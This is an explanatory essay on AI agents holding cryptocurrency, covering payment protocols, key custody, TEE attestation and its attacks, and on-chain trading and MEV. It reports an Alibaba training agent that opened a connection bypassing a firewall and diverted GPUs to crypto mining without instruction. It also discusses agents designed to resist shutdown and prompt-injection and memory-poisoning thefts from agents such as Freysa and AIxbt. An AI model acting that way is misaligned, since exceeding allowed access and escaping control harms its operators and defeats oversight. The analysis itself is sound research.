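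Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network. Others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records. The traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that caused it. In one episode, it had connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. The agent had not been told to do any of this and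 did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

The researchers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, and news reports have interpreted the phrase in two ways. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the incident with the convergent instrumental goals that safety researchers had warned about. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* emphasizes that the behaviour was a side effect and says the agent did not consciously decide to mine.

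The published account doesn't establish why the agent mined cryptocurrency. It includes no record of the agent's reasoning, no plan for spending the coins, and nothing about how much the agent mined or whose wallet would have received it. The agent may have been trying to get money, but it may equally have reproduced a mining script from its training data or followed instructions hidden in a file it read. The logs make an ordinary intruder less likely, but they don't rule out hidden instructions. It is also uncertain whether the model was ROME, because the account appears in a passage about preparing training data, some of which was generated by other models, including Claude. No outside party has corroborated the story in the coverage so far, and neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*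 (2026).

Mining is also an odd fit for the theory. In the scenarios that worry safety researchers, a system spends money to get computing power, whereas this agent used up its existing computing power to produce coins. That would make sense if it meant to buy something elsewhere, but *Let It Flow* gives no purpose for the mining or for the outside connection that might seem to suggest such a plan. It also reports the two as separate observations, although Marino and Juels write that the agent opened its tunnels in order to mine.

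The incident is better evidence for Marino and Juels's advice to test agents that aren't meant to have cryptocurrency, since nobody had asked this agent to do anything involving it. The alert also came from the company's own firewall, before anyone had looked at a blockchain.

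## The case that its importance to AI agents is overstated

People who want agents to have cryptocurrency and people who fear it both assume that it greatly changes what an agent can do. Sceptics doubt this for two independent reasons. The first, which mainly answers the advocates, is that agents don't need cryptocurrency because they can already pay through cards, bank accounts and other accounts that people let them use. The second, which mainly answers those who worry about a misaligned agent with money, is that cryptocurrency offers such an agent little protection. The ledger is public, companies can freeze the dollar tokens that agents mostly hold, and the services that turn tokens into cash check identities.

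### Agents that pay by card and bank account

An agent can use somebody else's bank account with their permission, even if, as Armstrong wrote, it can't get its own. Visa and Mastercard have both processed agents' purchases in regular service since December 2025, according to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that oversees a global system of identification codes for companies. The paper also describes a checkout that lets ChatGPT pay for goods through the payment company Stripe. CoinGeek reports that the US brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect their own agents and give them a separate account with limited funds. Marino and Juels acknowledge that several products already let agents buy things through existing card networks and bank accounts. These examples show that agents can pay without cryptocurrency, but not how much they spend that way.

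Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a good example of how such a scheme works. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lead to roughly this sequence:

1. The agent repeats the request back to the user, who approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The user confirms with a fingerprint or something similar.
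2. The approval produces two signed documents called open mandates. One sets conditions on what the agent may buy, and the other sets the budget and the permitted means of payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and both should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent puts together an order and the merchant signs it. The agent then uses its own key to sign two closed mandates, which apply to that order only.
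4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases the payment details.
5. The merchant checks the mandate for the purchase, its payment processor charges the card, and the parties receive signed receipts.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even if a company uses a language model to communicate. The agent may not present a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first, which is meant to stop it from buying the tickets twice. If something goes wrong, the mandates and receipts show what the user authorized and what each party agreed to.

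The payment is tied to the user's identity, because the bank issued the card to a person and the agent only has permission to use it. The agent has a private key, as a crypto agent does, but its signature cannot authorize a payment without an open mandate. The user normally signs that mandate, although an agent provider on a list of trusted providers can also do so. On Ethereum, by contrast, a valid signature from the key is enough. PayPal says that the user, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable under AP2, "and not the agent". Mastercard says its equivalent, Verifiable Intent, also confirms which cardholder authorized the agent.

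### Small payments and strangers

The case for cryptocurrency is stronger for payments of a few cents, which fixed card fees make uneconomic. But Allen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that fees were the main obstacle. People have tried to introduce tiny payments throughout the web's history, but shoppers disliked deciding whether each page was worth a few cents. Online shops did better by combining purchases. Tiny payments didn't catch on even after cryptocurrency made paying cheaper, because people still had to make those decisions. Agents can make them quickly under a policy that the user sets once. On this account, agents make tiny payments practical, and cryptocurrency is one of several ways to settle them.

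Card companies also seem to find stablecoins useful. CoinGeek reports that in June 2026 Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, which covers very small payments and can use both cards and stablecoins. AP2 works with x402 as well as with cards, so an agent could pay a cent in USDC while the purchase stays tied to its user's identity. Advocates tend to present low cost and permissionless access together. Stablecoins may well be cheaper for tiny payments, but that doesn't mean the agent needs money it can hold without anybody's permission.

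A blockchain also doesn't establish whether an agent can trust a stranger. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, would give agents public registries of identities and reputations. Allen and colleagues point out that recording a claim on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate, and that practical fixes for reputation systems often amount to appointing trusted authorities.

### Agents with no lawful principal

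Advocates can reply that delegated accounts exclude an agent with no lawful principal, meaning no person or organization that the law recognizes it as acting for. Hearn's self-owning car would be one example, and an agent that outlived the company that launched it would be another. No user or trusted provider would sign its mandate, so no credential provider would release payment details. GLEIF assumes that agents always act under delegated authority, so its account doesn't cover this case. A self-hosted wallet would work for such an agent as well as for anyone else.

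The reply is correct, but it defends a much narrower claim than the one advocates usually make. Nearly all the agents they describe shop, research or trade on someone's behalf. Agents that act for no one worry safety researchers most, because no one is responsible for them. A sceptic can therefore accept that ownerless agents need cryptocurrency but still question how many there are and whether anyone should want more of them.

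A more practical version of the reply starts from GLEIF's expectation that agents will work in groups, with many short-lived helpers for separate parts of a task. Whoever is responsible for them would have to issue and revoke credentials often, perhaps while the work is under way, which could be difficult if an outside company must approve each one. AP2's current rules don't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. A program can create a thousand crypto wallets for free and put a few cents in each. This advantage applies even to agents with respectable owners, but it may disappear if payment companies find a good way to handle delegation.

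### A poor refuge

The sceptics' second argument concerns how safe an agent's money would be once it holds cryptocurrency. An agent that avoids one risk may take on another. For example, if it holds ether to avoid an issuer freezing its funds, it risks a sharp fall in ether's price.

But Marino and Juels observe that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them, which suggests that the controls have limits. A freeze works only if somebody notices the right address and acts before the money moves. The sceptics' argument therefore depends partly on how often investigators can trace stolen funds and how much issuers freeze in practice.

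The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, is sceptical for a different reason. BIS's *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) sets three tests for the money at the centre of an economy:

- Singleness: people accept money from different issuers at full value, without checking who issued it.
- Elasticity: the system can supply more money when large payments fall due.
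- Integrity: the system resists fraud, money laundering and other crime.

The BIS finds that stablecoins do badly on all three tests. They often trade at slightly different prices, and an issuer creates new tokens only when someone pays for them in full upfront. The integrity test is the most relevant to agents. Stablecoins are bearer instruments, so whoever has the token can spend it, as with a banknote. They can move between addresses without involving the issuer, and their users don't go through the identity checks that banks make. The BIS describes them as "the go-to choice for illicit use".

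If criminals prefer stablecoins, it is hard to dismiss stablecoins as a poor refuge, which weakens the sceptics' case. Both claims can be true, because an issuer may be able to freeze any address it is told about but never hear of most of the addresses that criminals use. An agent's safety would then depend on remaining unnoticed, and stablecoins would be a better refuge than the second strand suggests.

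The integrity test also applies to a whole monetary system, so money can fail it and still be a sensible way for an agent to buy weather data. The BIS accepts that stablecoins might have a secondary role, but it would prefer to put central bank money, bank deposits and government bonds on a shared programmable platform run under ordinary financial regulation. The BIS is an organization of central banks, so it has an obvious interest in that outcome. If the platform were built, though, software could get many of the benefits of programmable money without a permissionless system.

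### Automation and two kinds of autonomy

Allen and colleagues wrote their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities. They include a chapter of "misconceptions and half-truths", one of which is that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by allowing it to earn, spend and survive on its own. They think this confuses three things:

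- Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules written in advance.
- Execution autonomy is the ability of a program to keep running when people try to stop or alter it.
- Automation means that software can carry out a task, such as a payment, without a person approving each step.

A modern AI agent has a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but its operator can usually shut down the server it runs on. The automated market maker described earlier cannot learn, but nobody can easily stop it from trading.

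Allen and colleagues conclude that a wallet provides only automation. A private key lets an agent trade and pay without waiting for approval, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or prevent its operator from switching it off. Agents can also trade and pay this way without a blockchain, by using conventional financial systems through software.

The conclusion is right about the wallet itself. But money can help an agent gain execution autonomy in other ways, for instance by renting a second computer that its operator doesn't know about. A wallet alone wouldn't get an agent to this third stage in Qu and colleagues' list, but it could be part of what the agent needs.

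Allen and colleagues also concede that blockchain payments can be neutral, meaning the system treats an agent's transaction the same as a person's, and that they resist censorship. AP2 shows why neutrality might matter. Its documentation allows a merchant to attach a signal to the card network and the issuing bank that an agent made the purchase. This helps them detect fraud, but it also lets them refuse agents as a class. An Ethereum transaction has no such field. However, this neutrality applies only to the ledger, and an agent that holds USDC still depends on the issuer, Circle.

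### Whether Juels's two positions are consistent

Ari Juels co-wrote the paper on the dangers of crypto agents and co-edited the IC3 survey, which says that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous. The two works contradict each other less than they seem to, because the paper uses "Autonomy" to describe the harm, which can continue after somebody switches off the agent. The censorship resistance that the survey counts as a benefit is the same property that the paper calls "sovereignty" and counts as a danger.

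The survey also includes warnings about unstoppable agents and about rogue smart contracts that would offer a reward for a crime and use a language model to judge from news reports whether it had happened. This would supply the judge missing from the bounty in Marino and Juels's scenario. Allen and colleagues add that the service supplying the model could refuse such requests, although someone might set up a service that didn't.

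The two works are harder to reconcile on what ordinary money can do. Marino and Juels say the new kinds of harm they describe don't arise when agents use ordinary money. But if conventional finance offers the same automation, according to the survey, an agent could do much of what it does with a crypto wallet with a payment card instead, and only payments that are unusually hard to block, trace or reverse would be new. The survey leaves open which of the threats are realistic. Juels is one of its 25 authors and may not agree with every sentence in it. On balance the two positions are consistent, but the survey supports a more modest danger than the paper claims.

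### The questions that divide the three views

Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to nine questions:

1. Can software hold funds that no person controls? If somebody always has a copy of the key or can switch off the machine, both the advocates' independent agent and the critics' unstoppable one are less plausible.
2. Can an agent earn money on blockchains by trading or by launching tokens? A wallet with nothing in it is neither very useful nor very dangerous.
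3. Can an agent take money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts? Theft would spare it the trouble of finding customers.
4. How well can investigators trace funds on a blockchain? Sceptics need tracing to work often and quickly.
5. Do mixers (which pool many users' funds), privacy coins (which can hide payment details) and bridges defeat tracing? If they do, a public ledger offers much less protection.
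6. Who can freeze, block or reverse transactions? Advocates want few such powers, while the case that cryptocurrency is a poor refuge depends on them.
7. Can an agent spend or sell a large holding? A fortune it can't exchange for computing power or people's help would give it little influence.
8. What does the law require of wallets, exchanges and decentralized finance? The answer affects whether an agent can avoid every business that must ask who its customer is.
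9. Has cryptocurrency helped criminals more than cash and banks do? Human criminals have had the same tools for years, and their record is the nearest available evidence of what a misaligned agent could do with them.

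## Whether software can hold funds that no person controls

Some software already holds funds that no person controls, such as an automated market maker whose developers gave nobody special powers over it. But a smart contract can't run a language model. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) quotes a developer at a decentralized cloud company who says that people cannot run AI agents on a blockchain. An AI agent runs on an ordinary computer and pays with a private key, so somebody has to decide where to keep the key.

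Control over the agent's money can mean the power to spend it, to stop the agent from spending it, or to steal it. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a company that can shut down the agent's server can stop the spending even if it can't move the money itself.

### Five ways to keep a key

The simplest arrangement is to store the key in a file that the agent's software can read. In *SoK*, a review of AI agents for blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) warn that these agents often need their users' private keys, which makes them worth attacking. In a separate security review, also titled *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework in which the model either controls the key directly or has delegated authority to sign. Delegation is safer if a separate program keeps the key, because an attacker who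 misleads the agent must still get each payment past that program, whereas one who copies the key can spend from anywhere until the wallet is empty.

In a company-run wallet, the company keeps the key and signs payments within the customer's spending limits. The company can refuse any payment, and the customer can usually change the limits, so people control the money.

A multisignature wallet has several keys and requires a set number of them to approve a transaction. On Ethereum, it is a smart contract that counts the signatures. Threshold cryptography achieves something similar with one key, which exists only as shares on different machines. The holders of enough shares compute a signature together without assembling the whole key, and the blockchain receives one ordinary signature. This saves gas, but outsiders can't tell from the ledger how many parties had to agree.

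Splitting a key keeps one person from controlling the funds only if different people hold the parts. Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* advertises "true autonomy" for agents by having several nodes of the company's Sapphire network manage their keys together. Whether someone could still control the funds depends on who runs those nodes and who can change their software.

The last option is to create the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and secrets from the machine's owner. This comes closest to giving software sole possession of money.

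| Where the key is | Who can spend | Who can stop the spending | Who can steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | The agent and anyone with a copy, often the developer | Whoever runs the server, if nobody has a copy | Anyone who breaks into the server or gets the model to reveal the key |
| A company-run wallet with limits | The agent, within the limits; the company | The company; usually the customer | An intruder or insider at the company; anyone who misleads the agent, up to the limit |
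| A multisignature wallet | Any group with enough keys | Any group whose refusal leaves too few keys | Anyone who gets enough keys |
| A key split into threshold shares | Any group with enough shares | Any group whose refusal leaves too few shares | Anyone who gets enough shares |
| A TEE | The code inside it | Whoever runs the machine | Anyone who defeats the chip, finds a flaw in the code or controls its updates |

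### A 2-of-3 wallet

Suppose a multisignature wallet holds 10,000 USDC and any two of its three keys can approve a payment. The agent has one key, its operator has another, and a lawyer keeps the third offline for recovery.

For an ordinary payment of 20 USDC, the agent signs, and the operator's server checks that the seller is on an approved list and adds the second signature. A thief who copies the agent's key can't spend anything with it alone. The operator and the lawyer can then move all 10,000 USDC to a new wallet and give the agent a new key. If the operator goes out of business, the agent and the lawyer can keep paying the bills. The operator can stop the agent by refusing to sign, but only if the lawyer refuses too.

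The operator and the lawyer can also take all the money, and the agent can't prevent it. More generally, in a wallet that needs m of n keys, someone with k keys can spend alone if

k ≥ m,

and can block everyone else if

n − k < m.

In a 2-of-3 wallet, someone with one key can neither spend the money nor block the other key holders from spending it, while someone with two keys can do both. If the agent holds one key and two people hold one each, the people control the wallet whenever they agree. If the agent held two keys, it could spend freely, and the holder of the third could neither stop it nor recover the money if a fire at its data centre destroyed its keys. A 2-of-2 wallet would let the agent and the operator each veto spending, but losing either key would lock up the money permanently.

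The calculation also assumes that the keys are separate. If the operator's approval server runs on the same machine as the agent, one break-in could expose both keys.

### How a TEE proves that nobody else has the key

In 2024 people from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, a firm that builds infrastructure for Ethereum, created an agent called TEE_HEE with its own account on X and its own Ethereum address. They wanted to prove that no person was secretly behind it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how they used TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. In outline, the proof works like this:

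1. The host starts a virtual machine in protected memory. The processor prevents the host's own software and administrators from reading or changing what is inside.
2. The processor computes a hash of the machine's contents and start-up settings. Any change to the code would produce a different hash.
3. The code inside generates a private key and keeps it there.
4. The code requests a quote, which is a signed certificate. It contains the hash, the hardware configuration, some data that the program chooses (such as its new address), and a signature that anyone can trace to Intel's public key.
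5. An outsider rebuilds the program from its published source code, compares the hashes and checks the signature.
6. The outsider reads the source code to make sure that it never sends the key anywhere.

Steps 4 and 5 are called remote attestation. TEE_HEE's program changed the password of its X account, then immediately requested a quote that included the account's name, so the quote showed that the program had already taken over the account.

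The outsider still has to trust several parties. The chip maker has to build a sound processor and protect its signing keys. The code has to be free of mistakes, because attestation shows which program ran but not whether it was well designed. Allen and colleagues note a similar limit with outside data, since a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a certain website but not that it rained. The host has to keep the machine running, because TEEs can protect a program's secrets and prevent tampering but don't provide the constant availability that blockchains are known for. A TEE therefore doesn't give an agent execution autonomy.

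If the software can be updated and still use the same key, whoever approves updates can approve a version that gives the money away. Ruling out updates prevents this, but then nobody can fix the software's mistakes. If the key exists on only one machine, the money is lost when that machine breaks.

### Attacks on server TEEs

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that undermine this kind of proof. All three required physical access to the server and inexpensive equipment connected to its memory. Battering RAM, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, exposed the memory of programs inside SGX, an older Intel TEE, and defeated attestation on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the secret key that an SGX server uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail, from largely the same group as WireTap, worked on newer servers, including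 those that use TDX.

A dishonest host who obtained an attestation key could run an agent without hardware protection, copy the agent's private key and still show the public a valid certificate that nobody could have copied it. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Customers therefore have to rely on locks, guards and the honesty of whoever holds the server.

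This is a bigger problem for ownerless agents than for most users of TEEs. A bank can rent protected machines from a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. People who want an agent that no company can switch off tend to prefer decentralized networks, which rent computers from strangers. Hu and colleagues say that one such network, Phala, keeps code private and correct even on machines run by random volunteers. But a volunteer has unlimited physical access to the server and, if the agent holds a lot of money, a strong motive to steal it.

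A host can also attack a protected program without touching the hardware, by running two copies of it. Both copies are genuine, but the host can feed them different information. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes cloning attacks on Phala, Ten and the Secret Network, three blockchains that rely on TEEs. Each network derived other keys from a secret shared among all its protected programs, so a leak from one machine could affect many users. The researchers reported the problems to the networks and recommended fixes.

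*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) compares ways of giving an agent a lasting identity. It lists a broken TEE among the unsolved weaknesses of Spore.fun, an experiment that ran agents on Phala's hardware.

### Attempts to remove the human

TEE_HEE was partly a response to Truth Terminal, an earlier agent with a human custodian. Truth Terminal's followers had no way to verify its independence. Giving TEE_HEE sole possession of an Ethereum key was easy because the program generated the key itself. Taking sole control of the X account took much more work. The program had to change the passwords of the account and its linked email address, remove the phone number and connected apps, and end every other login session.

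From this, the team concluded that cryptocurrency only "feels more native" to agents because people can hand over a key more completely than an account. They wrote that if X or the payment company Stripe ran part of its login system in attestable hardware, agents could have accounts there just as easily.

The team could shut down the single machine that ran TEE_HEE, and X could suspend its account. Its language model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, which could have cut the agent off or altered the model's answers. The team acknowledged that they simply trusted OpenRouter. They also programmed the agent to reveal its account credentials to them after seven days so that they could recover the account. They describe no backup of the Ethereum key, so shutting down the machine might have made any ether inaccessible to everyone, including the agent.

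Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala launched a more ambitious project, Spore.fun, in December 2024. Its agents were meant to pay for their own computing and create new agents if they prospered. One of its rules was that only AI could create AI. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the first agent's posts and the blockchain records, and interviewed two of the developers. The first agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but by May 2025 only the first agent survived. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to run it for 13 years at a dollar an hour if the holdings kept their value.

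So the surviving agent could pay its hosting bill, but other people could still shut it down. The developers had a kill switch for every agent. An interviewee told Hu and colleagues that the switch also stopped an agent automatically if its token had lost value for two weeks. X, where the agents found their audience, could limit or suspend them, and it required a verified phone number to use its developer tools. The developers also changed the agents' launch software after traders exploited newly launched agents. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much help are really living in the wild.

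Freysa, an agent that began as a public game in November 2024, later adopted a committee. A set number of its members must approve any change to the agent's code, according to onchainlu's newsletter article *Freysa*. No member can rewrite the agent alone, but enough of them together could presumably approve code that empties its wallet. 0xfreysa's *nitriding-agent*, a code repository from the project, contains an agent designed to run in a TEE in Amazon's cloud, with attestations that Amazon signs. In that design, Amazon both hosts the hardware and vouches for it, and either Amazon or the customer who rents the machine could switch the agent off.

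Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked on agents of this type and analysed ten public talks. Many participants valued these agents because no developer could take the money. Hu and colleagues write that the people who deploy such agents cannot shut them down, but the interviews support a weaker claim. A developer at a blockchain gaming studio said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", and two others described removing an agent's outside support as a way to stop it. Another participant said his company's key system could let one key, several keys or a vote control updates. One thought his team remained legally responsible for an agent because they controlled whether it stayed running.

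The best evidence for the stronger claim is a developer's comment that it is very difficult to prove an agent has stopped for good, because a copy might start again elsewhere. The sample is small, and most participants build or fund these products. However, their admissions about how easily agents stop are more credible because they are selling independence. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, likewise classifies most existing projects as agents that assist people. Its category for agents that fund themselves with blockchain income is one of the emptiest.

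### Safe keys and misled agents

An attacker stole $100,000 from AIxbt without needing the agent's private key. The agent's operator said the attacker got into the dashboard used to run it and queued instructions there. The agent carried them out, and its wallet signed the payment like any other. Keeping the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would have helped only if the TEE had also kept the attacker out of the dashboard.

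In Freysa's game, players paid to try to persuade an AI agent to release a prize pool, which its developers had instructed it not to do. *0xfreysa/agent* (Willison, 2024) reports that 195 people sent 482 messages, and that anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code. The price of a message started at $10 and rose to more than $440. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the winner got the agent to treat its function for paying out money as the one for accepting it, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function and paid out the whole pool of $47,316.

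An attacker can also manipulate an agent more slowly, through its memory. Spore.fun's agents stored the replies they received on X, and one participant told Hu and colleagues that people had repeated a claim about a certain token until an agent believed it owned the token. The TEE protected this false memory in the same way as the agent's other data.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* proposes tying the model more closely to the agent's private key by deriving the model's internal parameters from it. A mathematical proof could then show both which model produced an answer and which agent that model belongs to. This would reveal whether someone had swapped the model, as OpenRouter could have done to TEE_HEE, but it wouldn't stop someone from deceiving the correct model with false information.

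Spending limits are a more practical safeguard because they work even when the agent is wrong. A cap of $1,000 a day would have cut AIxbt's loss by about 99%, if the attacker couldn't change the cap from the same dashboard and somebody noticed the attack before the next day. A limit written in the model's instructions fails if someone persuades the model to ignore it. ElizaOS, the framework behind Spore.fun, can instead check proposed transactions in separate software and block those with low trust scores, according to Romandini and colleagues. But an intruder who controls the agent's server might be able to change that software too.

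Placing the spending limit in the signer or the wallet's own contract is safer. *tee hardened autonomous agent wallet with simplicity pre execution* (2026) proposes a Bitcoin wallet in which the agent drafts a payment and a separate program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) checks it against fixed rules before signing. The agent never has the key, so even a fully compromised model couldn't exceed the limit. Hu and colleagues describe only registries in the Ethereum standard ERC-8004, and these wouldn't cap a payment, though Mao and colleagues credit the standard with setting spending limits.

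A cap applies equally to good and bad payments, so an attacker can still take small amounts for as long as nobody is watching, and a low cap prevents large purchases that the agent ought to make. Somebody also has to choose the cap, and if they can raise it later, they have some control over the money. If nobody can raise it, the agent must stay within it even when the price of computing doubles.

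## Earning on blockchains by trading and by launching tokens

An agent that holds its own private key still needs money. It can earn some on a blockchain without an employer, a customer or a bank account, either by trading or by creating a token and hoping that people buy it. Anyone with a private key can do the same, so the agent has to compete with everyone else who has one, including professional trading firms.

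### Trades that bots compete for

Bots were making money on Ethereum long before language models could use a wallet. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder, Juels and colleagues, 2019) described bots that watched for profitable trades and paid higher fees to have their transactions processed before other people's. The paper introduced the term "miner extractable value" (MEV), because miners assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time. Validators have since replaced miners, and MEV now stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. A searcher is a trader, usually a bot, that looks for MEV and bids to capture it.

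Arbitrage means buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. For example, a bot might buy a token for 2 ETH on one exchange and sell it for 3 ETH on another. A smart contract can put both trades into one transaction that has no effect if either trade fails, so the bot can't be left with a token nobody wants. In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token at the normal price and sold it to them in the same transaction.

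A liquidation is a trade with a lending contract. Suppose someone deposits 10 ETH worth $30,000 and borrows 20,000 USDC. If ether falls to $2,400, the deposit is worth $24,000 and the loan may be too risky under the contract's rules. Anyone can then repay part of the loan in exchange for some of the deposit at a discount. A bot might repay 10,000 USDC and receive ether worth $10,500. Many bots watch the same loans, and the first to repay gets the discount.

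Arbitrage keeps prices consistent between exchanges and liquidations protect lenders, but a sandwich trade benefits only the bot that makes it. The bot detects that someone is about to buy a token, buys it first to push up the price, and sells as soon as the victim has bought.

### A sandwich, step by step

Suppose the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, which follows the x · y = k rule, charges no fees. A victim is about to spend 60,000 USDC on ether. The bot pays a block builder to put one of its trades right before the victim's and another right after.

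| Trade | Paid to the pool | Received | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot buys | 90,000 USDC | 29.13 ETH | 970.87 ETH and 3,090,000 USDC |
| The victim buys | 60,000 USDC | 18.49 ETH | 952.38 ETH and 3,150,000 USDC |
| The bot sells | 29.13 ETH | 93,476 USDC | 981.51 ETH and 3,056,524 USDC |

The bot gains about 3,476 USDC. The victim gets 18.49 ETH, almost 6% less than the 19.61 ETH the pool would have paid without the bot. If the pool charged 0.3% per trade, the bot would pay about 550 USDC in fees.

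The victim could have limited the loss by setting a minimum amount to receive. Trading software usually offers this setting, and the contract cancels the trade if the pool would pay less than the minimum. With a minimum of 99% of 19.61 ETH, the bot could have spent only about 15,000 USDC on its first trade and would have gained about 610 USDC. The victim could also have sent the order privately to a builder, which would have kept it off the public list of pending transactions.

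### How bidding passes the gain to builders and validators

Other bots can see the victim's order too, so they compete for the same gain. In 2019 they competed openly by raising their transaction fees. In one auction that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot bid 25.10 gwei per unit of gas and a rival bid 25.00. The rival raised its bid to 28.75 after 31 milliseconds, and the first bot raised its own to 28.81 another 55 milliseconds later.

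Much of the bidding now happens in private. A searcher sends its trades to a builder and offers a payment for including them. The builder assembles a block and bids to have it used. The validator proposing the next block usually takes the highest bid, which it receives through an intermediary called a relay.

Suppose two searchers find the 3,476 USDC sandwich. If one offers the builder 1,000 USDC, the other can offer 1,500 and still keep almost 2,000. Each has a reason to outbid the other until the payment approaches the whole gain. If the winner pays 3,100 USDC, it keeps 376 before gas. Builders also compete with each other, so the builder might have to pass 2,900 of the 3,100 on to the validator to win the block, leaving the validator with most of the money from the searcher's trade.

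*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui et al., 2025) estimates how searchers and builders divide the gains from arbitrage between pools on Ethereum and centralized exchanges such as Binance. The searcher trades with a pool and then makes the opposite trade on the exchange. From August 2023 to March 2025, 19 searchers made an estimated $233.8 million from about 7.2 million of these arbitrage trades and paid 61% of it to builders.

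| Searcher | Estimated revenue | Paid to builders | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million |
| "Kayle" (a label for an unidentified searcher) | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million |
| The other 16 | $63.0 million | $23.2 million | $39.8 million |

The typical trade is small. Wintermute's median revenue per trade was $11.36, of which it kept $1.65. However, Wintermute and SCP each have close ties to a builder, so some of what they pay builders probably stays within the same business. Searchers that spread their trades among several builders typically kept between 30% and 70% of their revenue. One searcher sent all its trades to a single builder and paid about $180,000 more than it earned. Wu and colleagues couldn't see the trades on centralized exchanges and inferred their prices,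 so they treat their estimates of revenue and profit as upper bounds.

Their figure also covers only one kind of MEV. They say it is comparable to everything searchers had made from arbitrage within single transactions since validators replaced miners in 2022. Sandwiches and liquidations would add to the total.

The market has become more concentrated. Wintermute, SCP and Kayle took about 73% of the revenue over the whole period, but about 90% by early 2025. The number of major searchers still active fell from 23 to 11. Newcomers can still succeed, as Kayle was a minor searcher until June 2024, but it sent about half of its trades to one builder as it rose. *MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar concentration among builders on BNB Smart Chain, which allows only approved builders. From April 2025 to February 2026, two of them produced over 87% of the blocks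 and captured about 90% of the MEV profits.

An anonymous agent would also have trouble with the arbitrage that Wu and colleagues studied, because half of each trade takes place on a centralized exchange, which generally checks its customers' identities. The agent could still try trades that take place entirely on a blockchain, but it would be competing in a market open to everyone.

### Language models as traders

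The bots in these auctions follow fixed rules. They compare prices, calculate a bid and send it within milliseconds, while a language model may need several seconds to write an answer. A model could write such a bot, but it is too slow to bid in the auctions itself. In tests of language models as traders, the models therefore mostly predict price movements over hours or days.

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how Nof1 gave leading models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, with no human intervention. The models had to base their trades on numerical market data. Hyperliquid allows positions much larger than a trader's deposit, which magnifies gains and losses.

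The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025 with six models. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek finished with $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%. By these figures, the models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Other reports give larger losses for GPT-5, including 63% in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

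The ranking depended heavily on when the contest ended. After nine days, DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. If Nof1 had ended the contest then, DeepSeek would have won with a gain of 120%, but it lost almost all of that gain over the next week or so. A single 17-day run isn't enough to tell whether Qwen was more skilled or luckier.

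Season 1.5, which ended in December 2025, used US stocks. ForkLog (2025) reports that an unreleased version of Grok made an average of 12% over two weeks and made money in all four competitions. Four gains are stronger evidence than one, but they all came from the same two weeks, so a rising market could have contributed to each. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second full season. ThinkAdvisor (2026) remarked that trading arenas tend to run only briefly, "perhaps because they mostly lose money".

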